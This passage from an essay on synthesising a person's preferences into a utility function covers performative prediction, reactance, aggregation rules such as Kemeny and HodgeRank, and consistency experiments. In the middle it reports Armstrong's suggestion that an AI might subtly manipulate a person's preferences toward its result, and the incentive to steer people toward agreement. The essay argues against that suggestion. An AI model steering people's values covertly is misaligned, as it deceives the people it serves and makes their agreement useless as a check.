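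Their argument needs two conditions. The quantity must stay within a fixed range, and the reaction must be continuous, so that a slightly different announcement never produces a sudden jump. Let a be the weight that the man hears for his career, and suppose that its weight afterwards is

0.8 − 0.5a

If he hears 0, his later weight is 0.8, above the announcement, and if he hears 1, it is 0.3, below the announcement. Since the later weight changes without jumps as the announcement rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Solving a = 0.8 − 0.5a gives about 0.533, so if he hears that weight, he ends up with it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many weights at once.

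This is the same equation as for the wish for complexity, but the feedback now runs through a person hearing a number, which makes the solution harder to interpret. An announcement of 0.533 correctly predicts the weight the man will give his career after hearing it, but the weight was 0.6 before he was told anything.

A confirmed announcement can also be a bad one. Suppose a second man's career also starts at 0.6, and he wants it to count for 0.2 less than whatever number he hears, or for nothing if the number is below 0.2. His reaction is continuous, so he must confirm some announcement. He confirms only 0, so a designer who wanted his agreement above all would have to tell him that his career doesn't matter.

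Without continuity, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose a contrarian gives his career a weight of 0.3 if he hears 0.5 or more, and 0.7 if he hears less than 0.5. Any announcement of 0.5 or more is at least 0.2 too high, and any announcement below 0.5 is more than 0.2 too low. The designer gets the smallest possible gap, 0.2, by announcing 0.5.

Armstrong's 2018 post briefly suggests how to handle such people. If a person will disagree equally with any result, he writes, we may as well ignore the disagreement. If the amount of disagreement depends on the result, the designer can minimise it and trade it off against the person's other values. For the contrarian, minimising it means announcing 0.5 and accepting a gap of 0.2.

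The second man's case shows why the trade-off matters as much as the minimising. Suppose the designer gives equal weight to the gap between the announcement and the man's original 0.6 and the gap between the announcement and his later view. Announcing 0 gives a total gap of 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, while announcing 0.6 gives 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, so it is better to tell him the truth and let him object.

### Correcting the announcement after each reaction

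A designer won't know the formula for anyone's reaction, so the obvious approach is to announce a result, see how the person reacts, announce the new weight and repeat. Computer scientists have studied this procedure since *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general framework. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later retrains its model, it uses data that the old model helped to produce.

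"Performative Prediction" calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use returns the same model. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the penalty for errors rises smoothly and steeply enough as the model moves away from the best one, and if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. For a single weight and a squared-error penalty, the second condition means that the person's later weight must move less than the announced weight does.

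The first man meets this condition, since his later weight moves half as far as the announcement, in the opposite direction. Starting from 0.6, the announcements go to 0.5, 0.55, 0.525 and so on towards 0.533. People who react more strongly cause trouble, although smaller corrections can help:

| Later weight after hearing a | Announcing the new weight each time | Moving only halfway to it |
|---|---|---|
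| 0.8 − 0.5a | Settles at 0.533 | Settles at 0.533 |
| 1.25 − 1.5a, kept between 0 and 1 | Ends up alternating between 0 and 1 | Settles at 0.5 |
| 0.3 after hearing 0.5 or more, otherwise 0.7 | Alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 | Alternates between about 0.43 and 0.57 |

The last column is a simple case of slowing the pace and preventing large jumps, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes as a remedy for retraining. Using earlier reactions helps too. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that plain retraining can't be guaranteed to converge any faster than earlier work had shown, then gives a method that converges faster by using data from previous rounds. For the first man, two rounds are enough if his reaction is a straight line. He went to 0.5 after hearing 0.6 and to 0.55 after hearing 0.5, and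 those two points determine the line, so the third announcement can be 0.533.

No single number is right for the contrarian. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this problem by choosing at random. They start from any learning method with "no regret", which means its long-run average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that picking at random among the models the method has produced is stable, however people react. For the contrarian, a designer could toss a coin between announcing 0.5 and 0.49. The contrarian's later weight would then average 0.5, and no fixed number would have matched his reactions much better than these two did.

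The method can require a great many trial models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs far fewer when the penalty is convex, or bowl-shaped. Halving the permitted error adds a roughly fixed number of trials, whereas with the earlier method it multiplies the number. The paper also shows that if reactions are weak enough, the average of the randomly chosen models is itself stable, so there is no need to randomise. Both results would help in a synthesis, since few people would tolerate a thousand announcements about what they value.

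It is doubtful how much of this carries over to one person, though. Being right on average is useful to a bank with thousands of customers, but the contrarian hears only one number, which is off by at least 0.2 whichever way the coin falls. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone uses it. A man who hears 0.6 on Monday, 0.5 on Tuesday and 0.55 on Wednesday will start reacting to the changes, and may conclude that he can get any answer from the machine. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on random choice to reactions that depend on everything that came before, but the result still concerns averages.

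Stability is also a poor measure of quality. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from the best available. In an extreme case from Perdomo, the chance of some event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is more, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above it is right on average, but the event happens about half the time and the forecasts don't help predict when. The average squared error is about 0.25. Announcing 0% would lower the chance to 1% and the error to 0.01.

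A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has a reason to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Similarly, a designer who judged a synthesis by how often people confirmed it would have a reason to make people predictable.

### How people react to unwanted advice

Whether the announced results stabilize depends on how strongly people react to them, which is a question for experiments. Psychologists call this reaction reactance. In 1966 Jack Brehm, who coined the term, proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened try to restore it, often by wanting what someone is steering them away from.

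Unwanted advice can feel like a threat of this kind, and a synthesis would often give such advice. A synthesis is most useful when its result differs from the person's immediate answer, but that is also when the person is most likely to feel pushed. Wanting something because an adviser opposes it doesn't show that a person's values have changed, though. Someone might reject a computed result out loud and still live by it. A designer also can't tell from the idea of reactance whether a person's values would shift by half as much as the announcement or by one and a half times as much, and whether repeated correction works depends on that difference. To find out, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen groups different weights, tell another group nothing, and measure everyone's priorities some weeks later.

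But people sometimes defend a choice they didn't make. If an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, the person often doesn't notice and gives reasons for choosing the substitute. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

People experiencing choice blindness accept a choice they never made because they think it was theirs, while people showing reactance resist pressure from someone else. The two situations are too different for a firm conclusion, but together they fit Armstrong's idea that people object to where a result comes from. Choice blindness also suggests that a person's agreement is weak evidence that the result is right.

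### Ignoring, involving or steering the person

A person may reject every result without changing his actual priorities. Armstrong is right that the designer can ignore this refusal when choosing between results, because it gives no reason to prefer one over another. But it may still be a reason not to act on any of them. If a patient refuses every treatment, the doctor shouldn't pick one and go ahead just because the refusal doesn't favor any of them.

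Disagreement about the number itself is rarely constant in this way. The 1954 argument shows that if a person's reaction is continuous and the scale has two ends, there is at least one announcement the person won't disagree with. The designer then has to decide whether that announcement is worth making, and it isn't for the man who always wants 0.2 less.

In 2019 Armstrong suggested that the person might help build the result, an idea he credited to Tim Genewein. A synthesis constructs a utility function rather than discovering an existing one, so there is some room for choice. The AI system could produce a first version and refine it in conversation with the person. This would directly address a person's objection to having their values computed for them.

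It would also be more honest than telling him "this is what you really prefer". One reader of the agenda worried that explaining that people have no actual preferences, and that the AI will just learn something adequate, would be bad publicity. Armstrong suggested saying instead that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. On this account, the man is right to deny that a machine has found his true preferences, because he never had a complete set of them.

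But conversation can create the preferences it is supposed to reveal. Armstrong's 2018 post imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction, and who turns against it if the description begins "lazy people can cheat by" but accepts it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". He therefore wanted the AI to consider only futures in which people develop their values without undue influence from the AI, though he admitted he had yet to define these futures. Involving people needs a similar limit on influence. One check is whether their contributions ever change the result. If they never do, the AI system is steering people to the result it started with instead of consulting them.

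Armstrong went further and suggested that if designers were confident the result was fairly safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". When a reader asked why, he answered that our preferences are inconsistent, so a person who is told their true preferences will probably insist on slightly different ones, because they won't let a machine tell them what they want.

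The reader was not persuaded, and asked why the AI shouldn't let people have those moments and change the result if they think they want to. Over time they might learn that being capricious with the AI doesn't serve them well. If they discovered that it was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less. In the earlier example, this discovery could turn a man who moves half as far as the announcement into one who moves one and a half times as far, and simple correction would then no longer settle on a result.

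Steering causes another problem even if nobody discovers it. If an AI system can move people towards a result, it can get them to agree with almost any result, including a mistaken one, so their agreement no longer helps to show whether the result is right. Armstrong himself had described the incentive to steer in 2018. Suppose an AI system expects that in ten years a man will give his career a weight of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and so acts on a weight of 0.5. Either way, his weight will differ by 0.3 from the one the system is using. If he also wants to agree with the result, the system has an incentive to push him towards 0.5, a value he would not have reached on his own. Armstrong noted that the man might find this dubious.

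His safeguard was that people's other preferences should stop the AI from forcibly rewriting them. The same preferences count against subtle steering. Someone who dislikes a machine telling him what he wants will presumably dislike it even more if the machine secretly changes what he wants, so a synthesis that gives this dislike its proper weight would normally rule out steering. The exception is when a person asks for it. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes may welcome an AI system that tries to reduce the craving, and since he knows what it is doing, he can tell it to stop.

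For most other people, the reader's suggestion seems better. If the man hears 0.6 and insists on 0.5, the AI system can act on 0.5 and ask him again in a year, when he may have forgotten that he was annoyed. This works less well for irreversible decisions, such as selling his business. For those, the system can wait until his answer has stopped changing.

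## Turning weighted preferences into one ordering

Once a designer has settled every weight, whether by averaging or by solving the equations, the options still have no order. The man who was choosing between the coast, the mountains and a city used to care equally about cost, quiet and food. Suppose that his meta-preferences have changed the weights, and that he ranks the places on each consideration as before:

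| Consideration | Weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.40 | Coast | Mountains | City |
| Quiet | 0.35 | Mountains | City | Coast |
| Food | 0.25 | City | Coast | Mountains |

The coast beats the mountains by 0.65 to 0.35, because it ranks higher on both cost and food. The mountains beat the city by 0.75 to 0.25, and the city beats the coast by 0.60 to 0.40. The ranking still forms a cycle, even though the weights are now unequal.

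He could drop the comparison with the least support, which is the city over the coast. That leaves the order coast, mountains, city. Or he could give each place 2 points for coming first on a consideration, 1 for second and 0 for last, then multiply the points by the weights and add them up. The mountains then get 1.10, the coast 1.05 and the city 0.85. Both orders are complete and transitive and use the same weights, but he would holiday on the coast under the first and in the mountains under the second.

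### Adding up needs a common scale

Armstrong's weighted sum can't produce a cycle, but calculating it takes more than rankings. It also requires measuring how much better one place is than another on each consideration, in units that make a point of cost worth the same as a point of quiet.

Scoring by places is a weighted sum that assumes the middle place is exactly halfway between the best and the worst. If each consideration is scored from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, the totals are 0.55 for the mountains, 0.525 for the coast and 0.425 for the city. But if the mountains are nearly as expensive as the city, they might deserve 0.1 for cost instead of 0.5. Their total would then fall to 0.39, moving them from first place to last.

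The ends of the scale matter as well. Suppose a week costs £400 on the coast, £500 in the mountains and £600 in the city. Then a travel agent mentions a cruise for £2,400, which is middling for quiet and food. If the most expensive option always gets 0 and the cheapest 1, the three original places now score 1, 0.95 and 0.9 for cost:

| | Total without the cruise | Total with the cruise |
|---|---|---|
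| Coast | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Mountains | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| City | 0.425 | 0.785 |
| Cruise | | 0.30 |

The city goes from last to first because of a cruise he would never take. A fixed scale, such as one point for every £100 saved, would prevent this, but the designer would need to know how much the man would pay for a quieter week.

Armstrong's 2019 agenda mentions two ways to set the scale. One is to apply a general principle, such as scaling every consideration from 0 to 1. The other is to look for trade-offs that people already have in mind. Armstrong thought a person's own exchange rate between preferences should ultimately decide how they combine. The cruise example is a good argument for the second, although many people have no exchange rate between quiet and food until someone asks them for one.

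Armstrong thought preferences about what kind of person to be were more fragile than preferences about the world, and for these he also considered using a smoothed minimum instead of a sum. This makes an option roughly as good as its worst feature, so a large gain in comfort can't make up for a complete loss of honesty. The method also needs a common scale, and it isn't much help with the holiday, since every place comes last on something.

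### Reversing as little as possible

If no common scale is available, a designer can work from the pairwise comparisons alone. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the order that disagrees least with the rankings it combines. For the man's holiday, this means adding up the weight that each order goes against:

| Order | Weight it goes against |
|---|---|
| Coast, mountains, city | 1.20 |
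| Mountains, city, coast | 1.30 |
| Mountains, coast, city | 1.50 |
| City, coast, mountains | 1.50 |
| Coast, city, mountains | 1.70 |
| City, mountains, coast | 1.80 |

The first order, for example, goes against the weights of 0.35 for the mountains over the coast, 0.25 for the city over the mountains and 0.60 for the city over the coast. It has the lowest total, and it is also the order he got by dropping the weakest comparison. The two methods always agree when three options form a cycle. With more options they may disagree, because one comparison can belong to several cycles. No known method finds Kemeny's order quickly in every case.

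The winning order exactly matches the man's ranking of the places by cost, even though cost has only 0.40 of the weight. The purist likewise got everything when simplicity was all or nothing. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If 0.03 of the weight moves from cost to quiet, quiet outweighs cost and the winning order becomes mountains, city, coast, with the coast falling from first to last. Two ways of calculating the weights can easily differ by more than that. Scoring by places gives mountains, coast, city both before and after the change.

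HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye introduced in "Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory" (2011), measures how much of the pattern is cyclic before ranking anything. It starts from the margins. The coast leads the mountains by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, the mountains lead the city by 0.50, and the city leads the coast by 0.20. If each place had a single score and each margin were a difference between two scores, the margins around the circle would add up to 0. They add up to 1. HodgeRank treats this surplus as the cyclic part, spreads it evenly over the three comparisons and subtracts it:

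| Comparison | Margin | Cyclic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast over mountains | 0.30 | 0.333 | −0.033 |
| Mountains over city | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| City over coast | 0.20 | 0.333 | −0.133 |

The remainders fit a single set of scores, with the city at 0, the coast at 0.133 and the mountains at 0.167. He got the same order by scoring places, and the two methods always agree when every pair has been compared and every comparison counts equally. HodgeRank also works when some comparisons are missing.

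Its more useful output may be the size of the cyclic part. The squares of the margins add up to 0.38, of which the cyclic part accounts for 0.333, or about 88%. So any single ranking captures very little of how the man compares the three places. A designer who saw only the final scores wouldn't know this.

HodgeRank puts the mountains ahead of the coast because they do much better against the city than the coast does, even though the coast wins the direct comparison. This can look unreasonable, because removing the city, which comes last, changes the first choice. If the city is fully booked, only the direct comparison remains, and the man should go to the coast. Kemeny's rule has the same problem. It chooses the coast from all three, but if the mountains are closed, the city beats the coast. In a cycle, every place loses to another, so whichever place a method chooses, removing one of the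 others can change the choice.

### The smallest repair

The pseudonymous writer niplav worked on the same problem without weights in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*. Each option is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the person prefers the first. A cycle is a loop of arrows, and a missing arrow between two options means that the person can't compare them. To make the preferences consistent, niplav's program tries every possible order of the options, counts the arrows it would have to add or remove to reach each one, and keeps the order that needs the fewest changes.

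This often leaves several orders tied. If someone has three options and prefers the first to the second, and that is all we know, the third can go anywhere, so three orders are equally close. In a larger example, a person has seven options, a to g, and seven preferences:

- They prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and c to e.
- They prefer e to f, f to g and g to b.

The preferences among b, c, e, f and g form a cycle. Of the 5,040 possible orders, the program found 49 that are equally close to these preferences. Nothing beats a, but it comes first in some of the 49 orders and sixth in others.

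The number of ties also grew with the number of options, which surprised niplav. Diagrams with three options had 3.9 closest orders on average, those with four had 9.4, and random samples with six had about 40. Only 5.6% of the diagrams with four options had a single closest order. These figures come from every possible diagram or from random ones, but most people's preferences are presumably less chaotic. Weights also help break ties. If the man's comparisons all counted the same, three orders would tie, but with support of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60, only one of the three needs the smallest change.

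niplav (2023) later summarised a longer investigation, which compared two methods of repair on seven criteria and found that two of the criteria were incompatible. It's easy to see how reasonable demands can conflict. Someone might want a repair that always yields one strict ranking, and also want it to treat the options alike whatever their names. If the man cares equally about cost, quiet and food, nothing distinguishes the coast from the mountains or the city except their names. Any strict ranking then treats them differently for no reason, so he has to give up one demand or the other.

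### Letting the person choose the repair

A comment on niplav's post said that people's meta-preferences should eventually have some say in how such conflicts are resolved, rather than leaving it entirely to the simplest repair. This is Armstrong's general approach to synthesis. Another comment suggested doing this by attaching penalties to particular changes, for example by counting removing an arrow as 1.5 times as bad as adding one.

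That penalty makes no difference if the result must be a complete ranking. Each preference a ranking keeps avoids one removal and one addition, so the ranking that keeps the most is best at any rate of exchange. The penalty matters when the repair may leave options unranked. Suppose again that the man's three comparisons count equally. He can reverse one, which takes one removal and one addition, or delete two and keep only the third.

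| Cost of removing an arrow | Cost of adding an arrow | Reverse one | Delete two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | A full ranking |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | One comparison, the rest left open |

Someone who hates to lose a preference they really have would choose the first line, and someone who hates to have preferences invented for them would choose the second. A designer can't know which describes the man without asking about his meta-preferences.

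But those meta-preferences may form a cycle too. Suppose he is considering three ways to deal with the holiday, and has three concerns about them, with the same weights as before:

| Concern about repairs | Weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full ranking close to his comparisons | 0.40 | Drop the weakest comparison | Score by places | Rank nothing |
| Even treatment of cost, quiet and food | 0.35 | Score by places | Rank nothing | Drop the weakest comparison |
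| No comparison reversed | 0.25 | Rank nothing | Drop the weakest comparison | Score by places |

These rankings are reasonable. Dropping the weakest comparison gives an order that follows cost throughout, which is hardly even treatment, but it reverses only one of his comparisons, whereas scoring by places reverses two. The rankings also form the same cycle as the holiday places did. If he chooses among the repairs by dropping the weakest comparison, he ends up with that method, and the same is true of scoring by places. If he leaves the repairs unranked, he has no reason to adopt either of the other methods, so the holiday places stay unranked too.

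The reference loop returns here, because which repair he should use depends on which repair he uses. Each of the three selects itself, as some voting rules do. A default would end the loop, as it does in Armstrong's scheme, but here it would also determine whether he goes to the coast or the mountains.

### Whether people want to be consistent

All these methods assume that a person would want the cycle gone. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this assumption with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

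The experiment had three parts. In the first, participants saw abstract rules illustrated with coloured circles and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms of decision theory, including transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second of these, someone who chooses A from A, B and C also gets A when only A and B are available.

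Six more rules were the opposites of these. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered.

In the second part, participants answered 33 questions about particular lotteries, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the axioms. In the third, each participant saw every case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. Their pay depended on one decision drawn at random from the whole experiment, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

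About 85% of participants accepted each axiom, and about 10% accepted each opposite. Accepting an axiom didn't help anyone follow it, though. People who had accepted one broke it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, which is no clear difference. They then dealt with the conflicts as follows:

| | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left inconsistent | Other |
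|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

This is encouraging for transitivity. Most people who saw that they had chosen in a circle changed their choices, hardly any gave up the rule, and nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite rule.

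The results for the other axioms are weaker. In an online version with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence, a more complicated axiom under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't change which one a person prefers. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, but they changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. Some may just have been agreeing with whatever rule was on the screen.

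Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new 451-person experiment focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the axioms, but found that people treat violations as mistakes only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, perhaps because the other axioms are too complicated for people to notice when they violate them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that only a handful of experiments have tested whether violations are mistakes, and that these involve some "education" or "preaching". A synthesis that asked people to correct their own cycles would have the same problem, because the question suggests there is something to correct.

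Still, the two axioms with the best support are the ones that matter for the holiday. Leaving the cycle alone violates transitivity, and both ways of repairing it violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the chosen place can change when a losing place becomes unavailable. A weighted sum on a fixed scale satisfies both axioms. If people want both, a designer should probably put more effort into finding their exchange rates and less into repairing cycles afterwards.

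Nielsen and Rehbeck's third part also suggests that, instead of using any of the formulas, we could simply show the man his cycle and let him decide which comparison to change. Fatigue limits how often this can work. In one version of the experiment, where choosing for oneself instead of following a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to resolve one for a given axiom and 65% at their last.

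### Ranking values by which is wiser

A larger attempt to turn comparisons of values into a ranking involved a group of people instead of one person. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, such as what a Christian girl thinking about an abortion should do.

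GPT-4, a language model, interviewed the participants about what they pay attention to when they make such choices. It turned the answers into short descriptions of values and merged those that described the same value. Participants then read stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed for a given context, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

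Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank to find the best values, with judgements of wisdom in place of links between web pages. The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who said they had considered or had an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are.

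The graph contained only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows. They write that their process "has no answer" for cycles, which they expect where a question is really about who wins and who loses. They suggest voting in such cases, or training separate AI models for different people. They could have kept the arrows, because PageRank can score values that form a cycle. But the scores would not have shown the disagreement, just as HodgeRank's scores alone would not show how cyclic the man's comparisons are.

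Finding only one cycle offers limited reassurance, because 85 values make 3,570 pairs and 100 arrows can cover fewer than 3% of them, so most possible cycles had no chance to appear. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases could have influenced the judgements. In the judgements' favour, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, including people who had seen others place a different value above it.

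The study is more useful for how it avoided conflicts. Some disappeared when the interview moved past slogans to what people cared about. Others did because the two values applied in different contexts, or because people on both sides accepted a third value that balanced the two. Klingefjord and colleagues left out the remaining conflicts, about 4%, without choosing between the values.

The man's cycle might disappear in the same way. Perhaps he cares about cost only in years when money is short. In other years only quiet and food count, with weights of 0.35 and 0.25, and he prefers the mountains to both the city and the coast, and the city to the coast. The weight of 0.40 for cost would then be an average over good and bad years, and the cycle would come from applying that average to every year.

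All three researchers have since joined a larger group that includes Tan Zhi-Xuan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the aim from AI systems to institutions and propose to align both with "thick models of value".

### Whether the ordering should be complete

The choices of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants are evidence that people want to avoid cycles. But participants had to choose one lottery from every set, so their choices can't show whether people's preferences are complete.

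Suppose a woman can't decide between a year looking after her grandmother and a year working on a ship, and offering her an extra £500 for the year at sea doesn't help her decide. She doesn't prefer either year, but she isn't indifferent either, because then the £500 would have been enough to make her choose the ship. The philosopher Joseph Raz regarded this pattern as the mark of values that have no common measure. No utility function fits her preferences. A function that gave the two years the same number would imply that she'd choose the ship for an extra £500, and one that gave them different numbers would imply a preference that she denies having.

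In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that human values are often like this, that the resulting preferences are incomplete, and that rationality doesn't require anyone to complete them. A designer who fills the gaps adds preferences the person doesn't have. niplav's method counts a missing comparison as an inconsistency, but niplav adopted that standard "purely out of convenience" and doesn't endorse it as an ideal.

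Armstrong defended utility functions on practical grounds in 2019. He granted that human preferences are very far from being utility functions. He chose the form because a powerful AI system may modify itself, and utility functions seem much more stable under self-modification than other kinds of preference. He denied choosing it for its elegance. He expected human preferences to become fixed before long anyway, and thought it better to start with something stable than to let something unstable change at random until it settled. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations.

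The woman's case shows what could go wrong without a single ordering. She has accepted the year at sea with the extra £500. Someone offers her the year with her grandmother instead, and she agrees because she has no preference between the two. Then someone offers her the year at sea without the £500, and she agrees again, so she ends up with the same year at sea but £500 less.

She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. Having given up the year at sea with the money, she would refuse the same year without it. But from then on she behaves as if she ranked her grandmother above the ship. If the offers had come in a different order, she might have behaved as if she ranked the ship higher. In an AI system that acts for her over many years, such accidents of timing could fill one gap in her preferences after another, which is roughly the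 wandering that Armstrong wanted to avoid.

His argument gives a reason to build the system with a complete ordering, but it doesn't show that the woman has one. Stability also has a drawback here. If the designer gives the year with her grandmother 50 points and the year at sea 50.1, the system will send her to sea, and a stable system will keep doing so even after everyone has forgotten that the extra 0.1 was a guess.

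A reader of Armstrong's agenda had a different doubt about the form. If a designer wants a robot that accepts correction, that preference is about how the robot makes decisions. Turning it into a number for each state of the world takes several conversions, and each can introduce errors if the robot predicts badly. The reader acknowledged that these conversions might be essential to making such a system stable.

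A designer who doesn't need complete stability can keep only the comparisons on which all the acceptable repairs agree. Dropping the weakest comparison and scoring by places both put the city last, although the city beats the coast in a direct comparison. The runner-up under Kemeny's rule, which lost by only 1.30 to 1.20, puts the city above the coast. If the designer also accepts that order, the three agree only that the mountains are better than the city. That rules out the city and leaves the man to choose between the coast and the mountains.
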